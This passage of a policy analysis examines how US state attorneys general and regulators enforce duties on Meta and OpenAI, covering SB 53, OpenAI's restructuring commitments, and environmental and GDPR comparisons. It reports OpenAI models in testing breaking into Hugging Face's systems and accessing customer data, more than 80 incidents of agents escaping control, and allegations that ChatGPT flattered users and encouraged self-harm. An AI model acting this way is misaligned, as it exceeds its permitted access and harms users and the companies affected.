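The states argue that they obtained more than a court would have given them. The Wisconsin Department of Justice calls the changes more significant and comprehensive than any a court had previously ordered. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, stressed that the changes would take effect within months, with "no more waiting". A verdict would probably have led to appeals, and the judge might not have ordered time limits or age checks. But the investigation and lawsuit had already taken five years, so an Instagram user who was 13 at the start was an adult by the end.

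The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the settlement a bad deal for all internet users, especially teenagers (EFF, 2026). It objects first to the age checks, which adults must also go through. Adults who open a new account and decline the checks will be treated as teenagers after two weeks. The settlement limits how often Meta can mistake minors for adults but not how often it can mistake adults for minors, and it offers misclassified adults only an appeal.

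EFF also objects to the settlement's effect on teenagers' privacy. A teenager who wants looser restrictions must link their account to a parent's, which lets the parent see whom the teenager exchanges messages with and how long they spend on the apps. Meta will have to monitor users for signs that they have evaded the age checks. It must delete most of the data it collects solely for those checks, but only after a "reasonable period", which the settlement does not define.

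EFF's most serious concern is about speech. The settlement requires Meta to keep inappropriate content away from teenagers and defines that content by Meta's own rules, which EFF says the company has used to remove information about abortion medication. An attorney general who interprets the rules more strictly than Meta does could now threaten to enforce the settlement. EFF argues that Meta would lack the First Amendment defenses it could have raised against a statute. Any of the 47 states could try this, though it is unknown whether any will.

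Other critics think the settlement restricts Meta too little. In *Meta settles in landmark child safety trial*, the 5Rights Foundation objects that the settlement relies on access restrictions and optional features instead of changing the default design that keeps children on the apps. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, notes that it does not address infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts. Meta has less to fear from this criticism than from EFF's, because time limits let it keep the rest of its design. In its announcement, Meta (2026) called the terms a "new industry standard" and urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt them.

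### The lawsuits against OpenAI

States are now making similar arguments against an AI developer. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) describes the lawsuit as a likely model for other plaintiffs. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in a court in their own state. The eight complaints share long identical passages and the same counsel, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

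In the October suits, the states mainly claim that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT has encouraged or failed to discourage suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of designing some models to flatter users and imitate human emotion so that people would become dependent on them. Separately, they claim that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

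Several allegations concern AI safety promises that injured customers would be unlikely to sue over. The states say OpenAI created a false impression of safety by pledging to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research and then not doing so. They also warn that AI agents could commit computer crimes or deceive people against their users' wishes. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If courts accept these claims, states without a frontier AI statute could use consumer law to punish some broken safety commitments.

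The states must show that OpenAI's statements were deceptive or its conduct unfair under each state's law. Like Kentucky in its case against Character.AI, they do not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular injury. General assurances that a product is trustworthy may be harder to prove false than a specific claim, such as the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app.

All eight October suits were at the pleading stage when Bernard and Hendrix reviewed them four days after filing. Courts usually take months to decide whether a complaint is legally valid, so the first rulings may not come until 2027. Counting Florida's suit, nine state courts may have to consider many of the same claims. A loss in one state would not end the other cases, but OpenAI could offer each attorney general different settlement terms.

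### What attorneys general usually do

The Meta and OpenAI lawsuits are unusual. Cox, Widman and Totten collected every case that state and federal enforcers resolved under general UDAP laws in 2014, including settlements that never reached court. They requested records from the states, searched public sources and coded 147 pieces of information for each of 798 cases.

| Who brought the case | Cases resolved in 2014 |
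|---|---|
| One state acting alone | 671 |
| FTC alone | 94 |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alone | 10 |
| Two or more enforcers together | 23 |

States acted alone in 97 percent of the cases they took part in, usually against small targets. In just over half of the single-state cases, the defendants were only individuals, or the largest business had no more than six employees or revenue below $592,000. Only 47 cases, or 7 percent, involved a company with more than 400 employees or revenue above $166 million. Home repair and car sales were the most common subjects, while websites and data services accounted for five cases.

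Large companies were more likely to face a coalition. Seven cases involved at least 42 states, and the defendants were mostly mortgage, phone and drug companies, with median revenue of about $3 billion. A frontier developer would usually be among these large companies. States in a coalition can divide the work and share experts. Single states can win large sums too, as Texas did from Meta over biometric data.

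Together, the states and the FTC won 31 of the 32 cases that a judge, jury or hearing officer decided. But most defendants settled, and another 104 state cases ended by default because the defendant never responded. The record may mean that attorneys general choose strong cases, that small businesses cannot afford to fight, or both. It is a poor estimate of the chance of beating OpenAI, which can pay for years of litigation.

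Excluding default judgments, states obtained an order or promise about future conduct in almost 96 percent of their cases, compensation for consumers in about 65 percent and money for the government in 73 percent. In 38 percent, they banned the defendant from some form of business. Such a ban may put a small home-repair contractor out of business, but no attorney general is likely to ask a court to ban OpenAI from selling AI.

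The total recovery of $4.2 billion is misleading because two national mortgage cases accounted for $3.1 billion of it. The data also cover only resolved cases, so they can't show how many violations attorneys general ignored or whether companies behaved better afterward. A single year is a weak basis for judging a state that resolves only a few cases annually.

Amy Widman, one of the three authors, repeated the study for 2018. By then federal enforcement had weakened and many states had tried to fill the gap, according to the abstract published by Public Citizen. Some states had also elected new attorneys general or changed their budgets and priorities, but they followed substantially the same strategies as in 2014. That suggests an office's strategies can persist under a new attorney general, although both years came before the wave of AI cases.

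### Whether an attorney general represents the victims

The law professor Margaret Lemos argued in a 2012 article that attorneys general are not necessarily better representatives than class-action lawyers. As Cox and colleagues summarize this line of criticism, the office has conflicts of interest when it seeks money for consumers. An attorney general represents the state and its taxpayers as well as the people a company harmed. A large penalty helps the state's budget and attracts good publicity, while refunds can be slow and expensive to distribute.

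Class-action lawyers have conflicts of interest too, but Rule 23 limits what they can do. Authors in the *Bartz* class received notices and could object or opt out, and almost 11 months passed between the settlement and final approval. In the Meta case, the judge approved the settlement on the day the parties asked her to. According to the joint motion, she had to consider whether it was "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy. Adults who will have to undergo age checks had no formal opportunity to object.

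Critics such as Lemos have therefore suggested applying some class-action safeguards to state lawsuits. Other scholars reply that these safeguards do not suit public enforcement, and that people with small losses need a public enforcer because class actions have become harder to bring. The case for notice and a right to opt out is strongest when a state settlement ends private claims. The Meta settlement did not end private claims, but it imposed lasting changes on people who were not parties, so a short public comment period would have been reasonable.

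The 2014 data only partly support the concern about money. States won compensation for consumers in about two-thirds of their cases, which does not suggest that they generally ignored victims. But of the money that went to the government, half had no single designated purpose, and about $36 million had no discernible basis in the documents. Voters would find it hard to judge whether an attorney general had spent such money well.

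Voters choose the attorney general in 43 states. This gives the public some control that class members lack, but it also favors cases that voters notice. Akin Gump's *State Attorneys General Flex New Muscle with Deceptive Trade Practices Laws* says that enforcement has become more politically charged and that attorneys general use it to raise their profile. Akin Gump, a law firm that businesses hire to defend them, has an interest in this view. Six of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October were due to elect an attorney general three weeks later. The timing does not show that the suits were political, since the alleged harm to children is serious whatever the date. But a suit over a misleading technical claim about model security is unlikely to win many votes, so an attorney general may not bring one.

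Attorneys general also have too few staff to pursue every good case. The 51 state enforcers in the 2014 data resolved an average of 13 cases each on their own. A long case against a frontier developer could take experienced lawyers away from dozens of complaints about contractors and car dealers, whose victims might recover their money sooner. An office that chooses the smaller cases may serve its citizens well, even though the developer goes unpunished.

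Some states deal with this shortage by hiring private firms and paying them a share of the recovery. The state risks little of its own money, but the firm earns more from a large payment than from a useful court order. For example, a firm on a 20 percent fee would earn $20 million from a $100 million settlement that required few changes to a chatbot, but $12 million from a $60 million settlement with strong safeguards for children. The attorney general can still choose the safeguards if the office, not the firm, controls the case. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), California's Supreme Court made that control a condition of such arrangements in public nuisance cases.

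Business groups accuse attorneys general of hiring outside lawyers who fund their election campaigns. Cox, Widman and Totten found outside counsel in only ten state cases from 2014, although court papers may not reveal every arrangement. The eight October suits against OpenAI may mark a change, because the same lawyers represent all eight states and are presumably from an outside firm. Sharing lawyers makes it affordable for a state the size of Montana to sue one of the world's largest AI companies. If the firm is paid a percentage of the recovery, each attorney general will need to check that a proposed settlement does more than earn the firm a large fee.

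## Leaving a duty to an attorney general alone

When an attorney general turns down a consumer case, the injured customers can sometimes still sue. Other duties have no such fallback, either because the law lets only the attorney general enforce them or because a breach injures nobody in particular. Examples include OpenAI's duty to pursue its charitable mission and a large developer's duty under California's SB 53 to follow its own safety framework. If the attorney general ignores a breach, the company will probably go unpunished.

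### Why attorneys general supervise charities

A charity holds its money for a purpose and has no shareholders who could sue directors for wasting it. Its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to sue. OpenAI is an extreme case because its mission as a Delaware nonprofit is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity".

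Donors generally cannot sue either, a rule OpenAI invoked against Musk. A charity's directors often can, but they are usually the people who approved the disputed decision.

California also has authority over OpenAI because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The state's charity supervision law makes its attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California.

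### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI originally wanted to restructure so that its nonprofit would no longer oversee its business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the company how it planned to move assets out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

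OpenAI changed its plan in 2025 under pressure from both offices. The business would become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), and the nonprofit would keep control of it. Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, to check the new terms. The states had considerable bargaining power then, because a lawsuit by either could have delayed the deal or scared off investors.

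Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed to a memorandum of understanding dated October 27, 2025, and Jennings announced a "statement of no objection" the next day. The two documents share many terms. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company has the nonprofit's mission. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only that mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may observe the company's board meetings but not sit on the board.

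The California memorandum (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) also gives the state several ways to monitor OpenAI. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to the mission or a material cut in its own rights over the company. The same applies to moving either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction at the nonprofit's expense.

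### What the states can do about a breach

If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the attorney general can sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The agreement sets no penalty. Because it is a contract, not a consent judgment, a court could not punish the first breach as a violation of a court order. The state would have to prove the breach and then ask for an order to comply. Damages would be of little use because California would struggle to show that it had lost money.

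Bonta also kept his powers under charity law. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had told him everything material, and he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". If he learned that OpenAI had concealed something material, he could challenge the restructuring itself. But a judge would hesitate to unwind it after investors had put in billions of dollars.

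The 21-day notice gives the attorney general advance warning of a transaction but no power to veto it. To stop the transaction, the attorney general would have to persuade a court within those three weeks or try to reverse it later. Selling shares to the public does not require notice unless the sale changes who controls the company or weakens the nonprofit's rights.

Delaware's announcement mentions advance notice of significant governance changes but no penalty or procedure for disputes. Jennings would probably have to sue on behalf of the beneficiaries, as she could have done without the commitments. The commitments would still help her by giving the court something more specific to enforce than a mission statement.

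Anyone can check some of the commitments, such as who sits on which board. It is much harder to prove that a director considered shareholders' interests when voting on a safety question. The agreements also mostly settle who makes safety decisions, not what they must decide, so OpenAI may have kept its promise even if the Safety and Security Committee reviewed a dangerous test and approved it.

Another weakness of the California agreement is that the state bargained partly for itself. The agreement's opening paragraphs mention the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to California, and the first commitment is to keep both headquarters there. An attorney general who is supposed to protect a charity for all of humanity might reasonably worry that strict enforcement would drive away a large employer. The state and OpenAI are the only parties and can end the agreement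 by written consent, so a future attorney general could give up these commitments without asking a judge.

Neither California nor Delaware appears to have accused OpenAI of breaching its 2025 commitments. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, published a coalition's letter asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to check whether OpenAI was keeping them. The coalition also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI's planned public offering. The coalition has no legal right to a reply from Bonta.

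### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within weeks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

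OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, a model needed the extra safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability, a conclusion it based on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. But OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

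The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release, and that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so someone needs to decide who is right when the wording is disputed. The duty to follow the framework means little if a developer can choose the most convenient reading of an unclear sentence after releasing a model. A court could settle the dispute, but only if the attorney general brings a case. Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation.

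Ten months later, the public still does not know what the office did with the complaint. It may have investigated and agreed with OpenAI, it may still be investigating, or it may never have had the staff to look. Investigators have good reason to keep their work confidential, since publicity can damage a company that did nothing wrong. But confidentiality also means the public cannot tell a careful decision not to sue from neglect.

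Bonta said in December that his office was monitoring compliance with SB 53, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). There is no public record of the state seeking a penalty under the law in its first 11 months.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion voluntarily. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

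The reason is probably how the law defines a critical safety incident. Most of the definition concerns events that cause death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion can be expensive and alarming without meeting this definition.

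OpenAI asked California to close part of the gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, including bypassing another company's security and compromising its confidential information. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

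Unlike a breach of a safety framework, the intrusion had an identifiable victim. Hugging Face said the intruding models had accessed five customer datasets. It could probably have claimed at least the cost of its investigation, but it does not appear to have sued OpenAI. Its chief executive instead called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose such incidents. The two companies may have settled privately, or Hugging Face may have decided a lawsuit against a major developer was not worth the trouble. Either way, no court would have examined OpenAI's conduct if enforcement had depended on the victim.

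Public officials reacted much faster than they had to the Midas complaint. A group of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On August 24, the Alabama Attorney General announced a subpoena. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

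Bonta sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. He accuses the company of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. He called the intrusion "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, including independent ones.

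The state's claims rest on older and more general law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists claims under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. News reports of the complaint mention no claim under the 2025 agreement or SB 53, so California apparently isn't seeking the penalty that the legislature created for frontier developers.

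At $2,500 per violation, 400 violations would add up to the $1 million penalty that SB 53 allows for one. The state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing. If a court found one violation by each of the two defendants for each of 80 incidents, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If it counted every Californian who relied on a misleading safety statement, the maximum could reach billions of dollars. In either case, the court orders may matter more than the penalty.

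One of the two defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose assets Bonta has a duty to protect. Any penalty it pays would come out of money meant for its charitable purpose, which is a reason to collect from the company where possible. It also shows how awkward it can be for one official to both protect a charity and oppose it in court.

### Finding out about a breach

An attorney general cannot act on a breach that nobody reports. SB 53 protects safety employees from retaliation when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly on any investigation. A watchdog group that complains to the attorney general is not entitled to updates.

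SB 53's protection for employees depends on whom they tell. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent safety evaluators. One of the three confirmed being OpenAI's contact with two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, for reviews of the Hugging Face incident, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients, so an employee with similar concerns would be safer writing to the attorney general, who may know much less about how to test an AI model than those evaluators do.

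A developer's public reports are less reliable than information the state can demand. The state says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as different definitions of an incident. Still, anyone relying on the public figure would have known about no more than a third of the total.

Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The study recommends that California build its capacity to assess models and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. Both steps would help the state bring a case, and the state could less easily claim ignorance if it didn't.

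Two bills from early December 2026 would add outside checks. Bonta is a sponsor of one, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which state senator Josh Becker introduced. Focal News reports that the act would apply to the five AI labs moving fastest. They would have to publish monthly reports on how much computing power they devote to safety and to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would also cap the share of computing power that a lab could use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, and require labs to wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter.

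A separate proposal, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, the stage at which the Hugging Face incident occurred. If the legislature passes either bill in 2027, that bill would normally take effect on January 1, 2028.

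### Exposing a failure to act

An attorney general with better information is still not obliged to use it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. State courts are similarly reluctant to order an attorney general to sue. Courts have good reason to hold back, since a judge is badly placed to decide whether an office should spend its money on an AI case or an elder fraud case.

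From 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. Readers can learn from a total how much information came in, but not whether the attorney general acted on it. The legislature could also require the attorney general to publish the number of complaints from outsiders, how many were investigated, how many were closed without action and how long each stage took. These figures would not identify any company under investigation.

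A deadline for answering complaints would reveal more. If the attorney general had been required to tell complainants within 120 days whether the office would investigate, had closed the matter or needed more time, The Midas Project would have had an answer by the summer. The office could keep its evidence confidential and still publish a short explanation when it closed a case, for example that the framework's wording supported the company's reading. Other developers would then know how the state interprets such wording.

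Under federal election law, if the Federal Election Commission does not act on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant can ask a court to declare the failure unlawful. If the commission then does not comply with the court's ruling within 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. A legislature could copy this for AI safety duties, though complainants would still need standing in federal court. A small office might spend its time answering weak complaints instead of investigating strong ones, so the legislature would have to pay for extra staff.

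### Whether to allow only one enforcer

The best argument for leaving enforcement of SB 53 to the attorney general is that developers write the rules they must follow. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as basically requiring a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. If anyone could sue over a broken promise, company lawyers would replace specific promises, such as a particular safeguard for every high-risk model, with vague ones, such as "considering appropriate measures," that carry little legal risk but don't help the public. An attorney general can overlook trivial breaches and so give developers less reason to be vague.

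A single office can also interpret the law consistently. If many plaintiffs could sue, one judge might accept OpenAI's reading of its framework while another rejected it, and the company would have to plan for both outcomes. A rival developer could also sue to obtain confidential documents or delay a product, and private enforcers who kept penalties of $1 million per violation would have reason to search for technical mistakes.

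However, consistency has little value if the office never announces how it interprets the duty. Developers learned nothing from the state about the Midas complaint, and an office that never brought a case would also be consistent. The fear of opportunistic lawsuits is a stronger argument for leaving enforcement to the attorney general, but it mainly counts against letting rivals sue or letting plaintiffs keep the penalties, and it doesn't justify leaving a complainant without a reply.

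California's record in 2026 suggests that an exclusive enforcer responds better to some breaches than to others. Bonta moved quickly against OpenAI after an incident that made headlines and had already drawn in other states. The Midas complaint was about the meaning of a sentence in a technical document, and it led to no public action. These are only two cases, and the complaint may have been weak. But a breach of a safety framework will usually look more like the Midas case, because frameworks are meant to prevent the kind of event that makes headlines.

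New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and their attorneys general will be able to seek penalties for similar breaches, so enforcement will no longer depend on one official's judgment. If California's attorney general ignores a credible complaint about a model offered nationwide, the complainant can try the other two states. This makes it more likely that someone will act, although all three attorneys general run for election and have limited staff. Developers will lose some consistency, since the three offices may read the same framework differently. The new laws don't help enforce OpenAI's charitable mission, which still depends on the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

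## Giving the duty to a standing regulator

A standing regulator has a narrower job than an attorney general, so it can examine a developer even when no model has made the news. The best evidence on how well this works comes from environmental agencies, because economists have spent decades comparing the agencies' actions with how much factories then polluted. European privacy law shows the effects when a regulator is slow to act.

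### Powers that do not need a victim

Water pollution law shows how a regulator's basic powers work together. An American paper mill may release only as much waste as its permit allows, and every major mill must measure its waste and report the figures each month. A mill that exceeds its limit has broken the law even if no neighbor notices, and its own report is the evidence of the violation. Employees have good reason to report honestly, because they risk prison if they falsify a report, while the company pays the fine if an honest report shows too much waste. Inspectors also check the mills, and *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) describes visits ranging from a quick look around the site to about 30 days of work that includes the inspectors' own sampling.

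A regulator can also demand information from companies it does not suspect of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots may do to children.

Some regulators can stop a practice before anyone proves harm. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after expanding its privacy notice, letting users object to training on their data and adding an age question. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked a court to stop the social network X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' posts. X suspended the practice within days and later agreed not to train on the posts it had already collected.

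### What one fine does to other companies

Shimshack and Ward measured the effect of enforcement using the monthly reports from 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. The mills committed 423 violations in that period. Regulators inspected the mills 2,132 times and issued 44 formal notices or orders without fines, but they imposed only 24 fines, averaging $48,000.

The two economists modeled how a mill's chance of exceeding its limit in a given month depended on whether the regulator had recently fined that mill or any other mill in the state. Regulators pay more attention to the worst polluters, which could make a simple comparison misleading. The model therefore accounts for each mill's average record and predicts each mill's inspections from how often the regulator visited other mills that month.

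In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined. The chance fell by 64 percent at those mills and by 67 percent at the fined mill, a difference that was not statistically significant. A state with 20 mills, each with a 2 percent chance of a violation in any month (close to the sample average), would average about five violations a year, and one fine would prevent about three of them.

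In the second year, the effect shrank to 27 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect. An additional inspection reduced violations, but by much less than an additional fine did.

This large estimate rests on only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 regulatory jurisdictions. A state that starts fining mills may also become stricter in ways the data do not capture, and the model would then overestimate the fine's effect. After a fine, mills reported similar compliance whether or not an inspector was present, which makes it less likely that they responded by falsifying their reports.

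*The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed existing studies and found that enforcement consistently reduced later violations, both at the targeted company and elsewhere, and significantly reduced emissions. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of air pollution from 116 mills, found that plants owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later survey by James Alm and Jay Shimshack, concludes that deterrence is important but cannot fully explain why companies comply.

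The mills were probably reacting less to the size of a $48,000 fine than to the news that their regulator was willing to fine anyone. Frontier developers would barely notice that amount, but they are few and follow each other closely, so they would also learn quickly that a regulator was willing to fine. The monthly reports would be harder to reproduce. A mill's waste can be weighed and compared with a permit limit, but a safety framework contains promises in ordinary language, such as the one that OpenAI and the Midas Project read differently. An AI regulator would need either measurable limits or staff who can judge whether a safeguard is adequate.

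### How enforcement can fade without a change in the law

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had most of its powers for decades, but how much it uses them varies. The figures below come from the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026). Each fiscal year ends on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Inspections | Civil cases concluded | Of which in court |
|---|---|---|---|
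| 2016 | 9,462 | 2,354 | 104 |
| 2021 | 3,305 | 1,613 | 115 |
| 2024 | 8,611 | 1,851 | 60 |
| 2025 | 8,296 | 2,127 | 49 |

The EPA presents 2025 as a success because it concluded more civil cases than in any of the previous eight years. It also assessed $652 million in civil penalties. But according to an Inside Climate News article reposted by e-mc2.gr, 69 percent of that came from one case, against the truck maker Hino Motors, and the government announced that penalty five days before President Trump took office. *Trump EPA touts enforcement, ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that former officials credit the Biden administration with the results.

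New cases better reflect what the agency is doing now, because a concluded case may have begun years earlier. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term* counts 16 lawsuits that the Justice Department filed for the EPA in the year after the inauguration, 76 percent fewer than in Biden's first year. *Making America Polluted Again* (Sellers, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) found only eight in the EPA's database, over a slightly shorter period. Both groups criticize the administration, but the EPA's table also shows the fewest court cases in ten years.

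The EPA handled more cases internally, which partly made up for the fall in lawsuits. But nearly 40 percent of the cases it settled that way between the inauguration and September 2025 involved two provisions, which cover industrial risk-management plans and drinking water systems. Sellers and colleagues also found that the average fine in newly filed internal cases fell by 29 percent, while the share with no fine rose from 18 to 29 percent. If other industries respond as the paper mills did, orders without fines will deter few violations.

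According to the Environmental Integrity Project, the EPA listed almost 700 facilities with high-priority air pollution violations, but only 12 percent of them had faced any enforcement action in the previous year. Among more than 3,000 facilities in significant breach of the Clean Water Act, the figure was 2 percent. The agency already knew about these violations, so better reporting alone would not have helped.

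Environmental enforcement has weakened partly because of staff losses and partly because of policy. The EPA relies on the Justice Department to file its lawsuits, and an analysis cited by the public radio station WTJX (2026) found that at least a third of the lawyers in the department's environment division had left. *DOJ's Environmental Enforcement Arm Has Been Captured by Industry, Critics Say* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the administration began requiring internal approval for enforcement that might affect energy production, and that critics say industry has captured the division. But inspections, lawsuits and fines have generally declined since 2012, under presidents of both parties. Private groups can still sue polluters when the government does not.

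### Whether a complainant can make a regulator act

European privacy law gives the public a stronger claim on the regulator. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, anyone who believes a company has mishandled their data can complain to a national authority without paying a fee or showing a loss. The authority must investigate as far as is appropriate. If it does not report on progress or the outcome within three months, the complainant can go to court.

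When a company operates across the EU, the data protection authority in the country of its main European base usually leads any case against it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission therefore supervises Meta, Google, TikTok and OpenAI, among others. It has imposed more than €4 billion in fines, far more than any other national authority, though companies have appealed against most of the largest fines.

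noyb, a campaign group that the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded, argues that the Irish authority is slow and lenient, and that the large fines owe much to pressure from elsewhere. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb complained that Facebook was forcing users to accept its use of their data. The decision took more than four and a half years. The Irish authority first proposed to fine Facebook between €28 million and €36 million and accepted its main legal argument. A board of European data protection authorities overruled it, and the fine rose to €210 million. In 2023 the same board made the Irish authority impose a €1.2 billion fine on Meta over data transfers to the United States, in a case where it had not wanted to impose any fine.

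These disputes support noyb's criticism, but they also show the value of letting other regulators review a lead authority's decision. The problem extends beyond Ireland. In 2025 noyb calculated that only 1.3 percent of cases before EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 had led to a fine. The right percentage is unclear because many complaints are trivial or end when the company corrects a mistake, but 1.3 percent seems implausibly low.

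The EU's Court of Justice has decided what a dissatisfied complainant can demand from a data protection authority. In December 2023 it held that judges must be able to review the substance of an authority's decision on a complaint in full. A German authority had declined to act against the credit agency SCHUFA and argued that judges should check only whether it had dealt with the complaint. In September 2024 the court ruled that an authority does not have to penalize every breach. A bank employee had looked at a customer's data without permission, the bank had disciplined her, and the authority could reasonably decide not to act. In January 2025 the court ruled that an authority cannot reject complaints merely because the same person has filed many, in that case 77 in about 20 months.

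A complainant can therefore insist on a proper investigation and a reasoned answer, but generally not on a fine. Even that right would have been a great improvement for the Midas Project in California. But the GDPR protects only people whose data a company has handled. A similar right for AI safety would have to cover people who have not been harmed, such as watchdog groups and researchers.

The three-month deadline only requires the regulator to give an update, not to reach a decision. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will limit most cross-border investigations to roughly 12 to 15 months, with extensions for complex cases. noyb wanted deadlines but has criticized the new procedure as too complicated.

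Even a regulator that acts may lose in court or fail to collect a fine, as several authorities have found with the facial recognition company Clearview AI. In 2023, OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month of an order from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. Almost two years later, in December 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to be open about it. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

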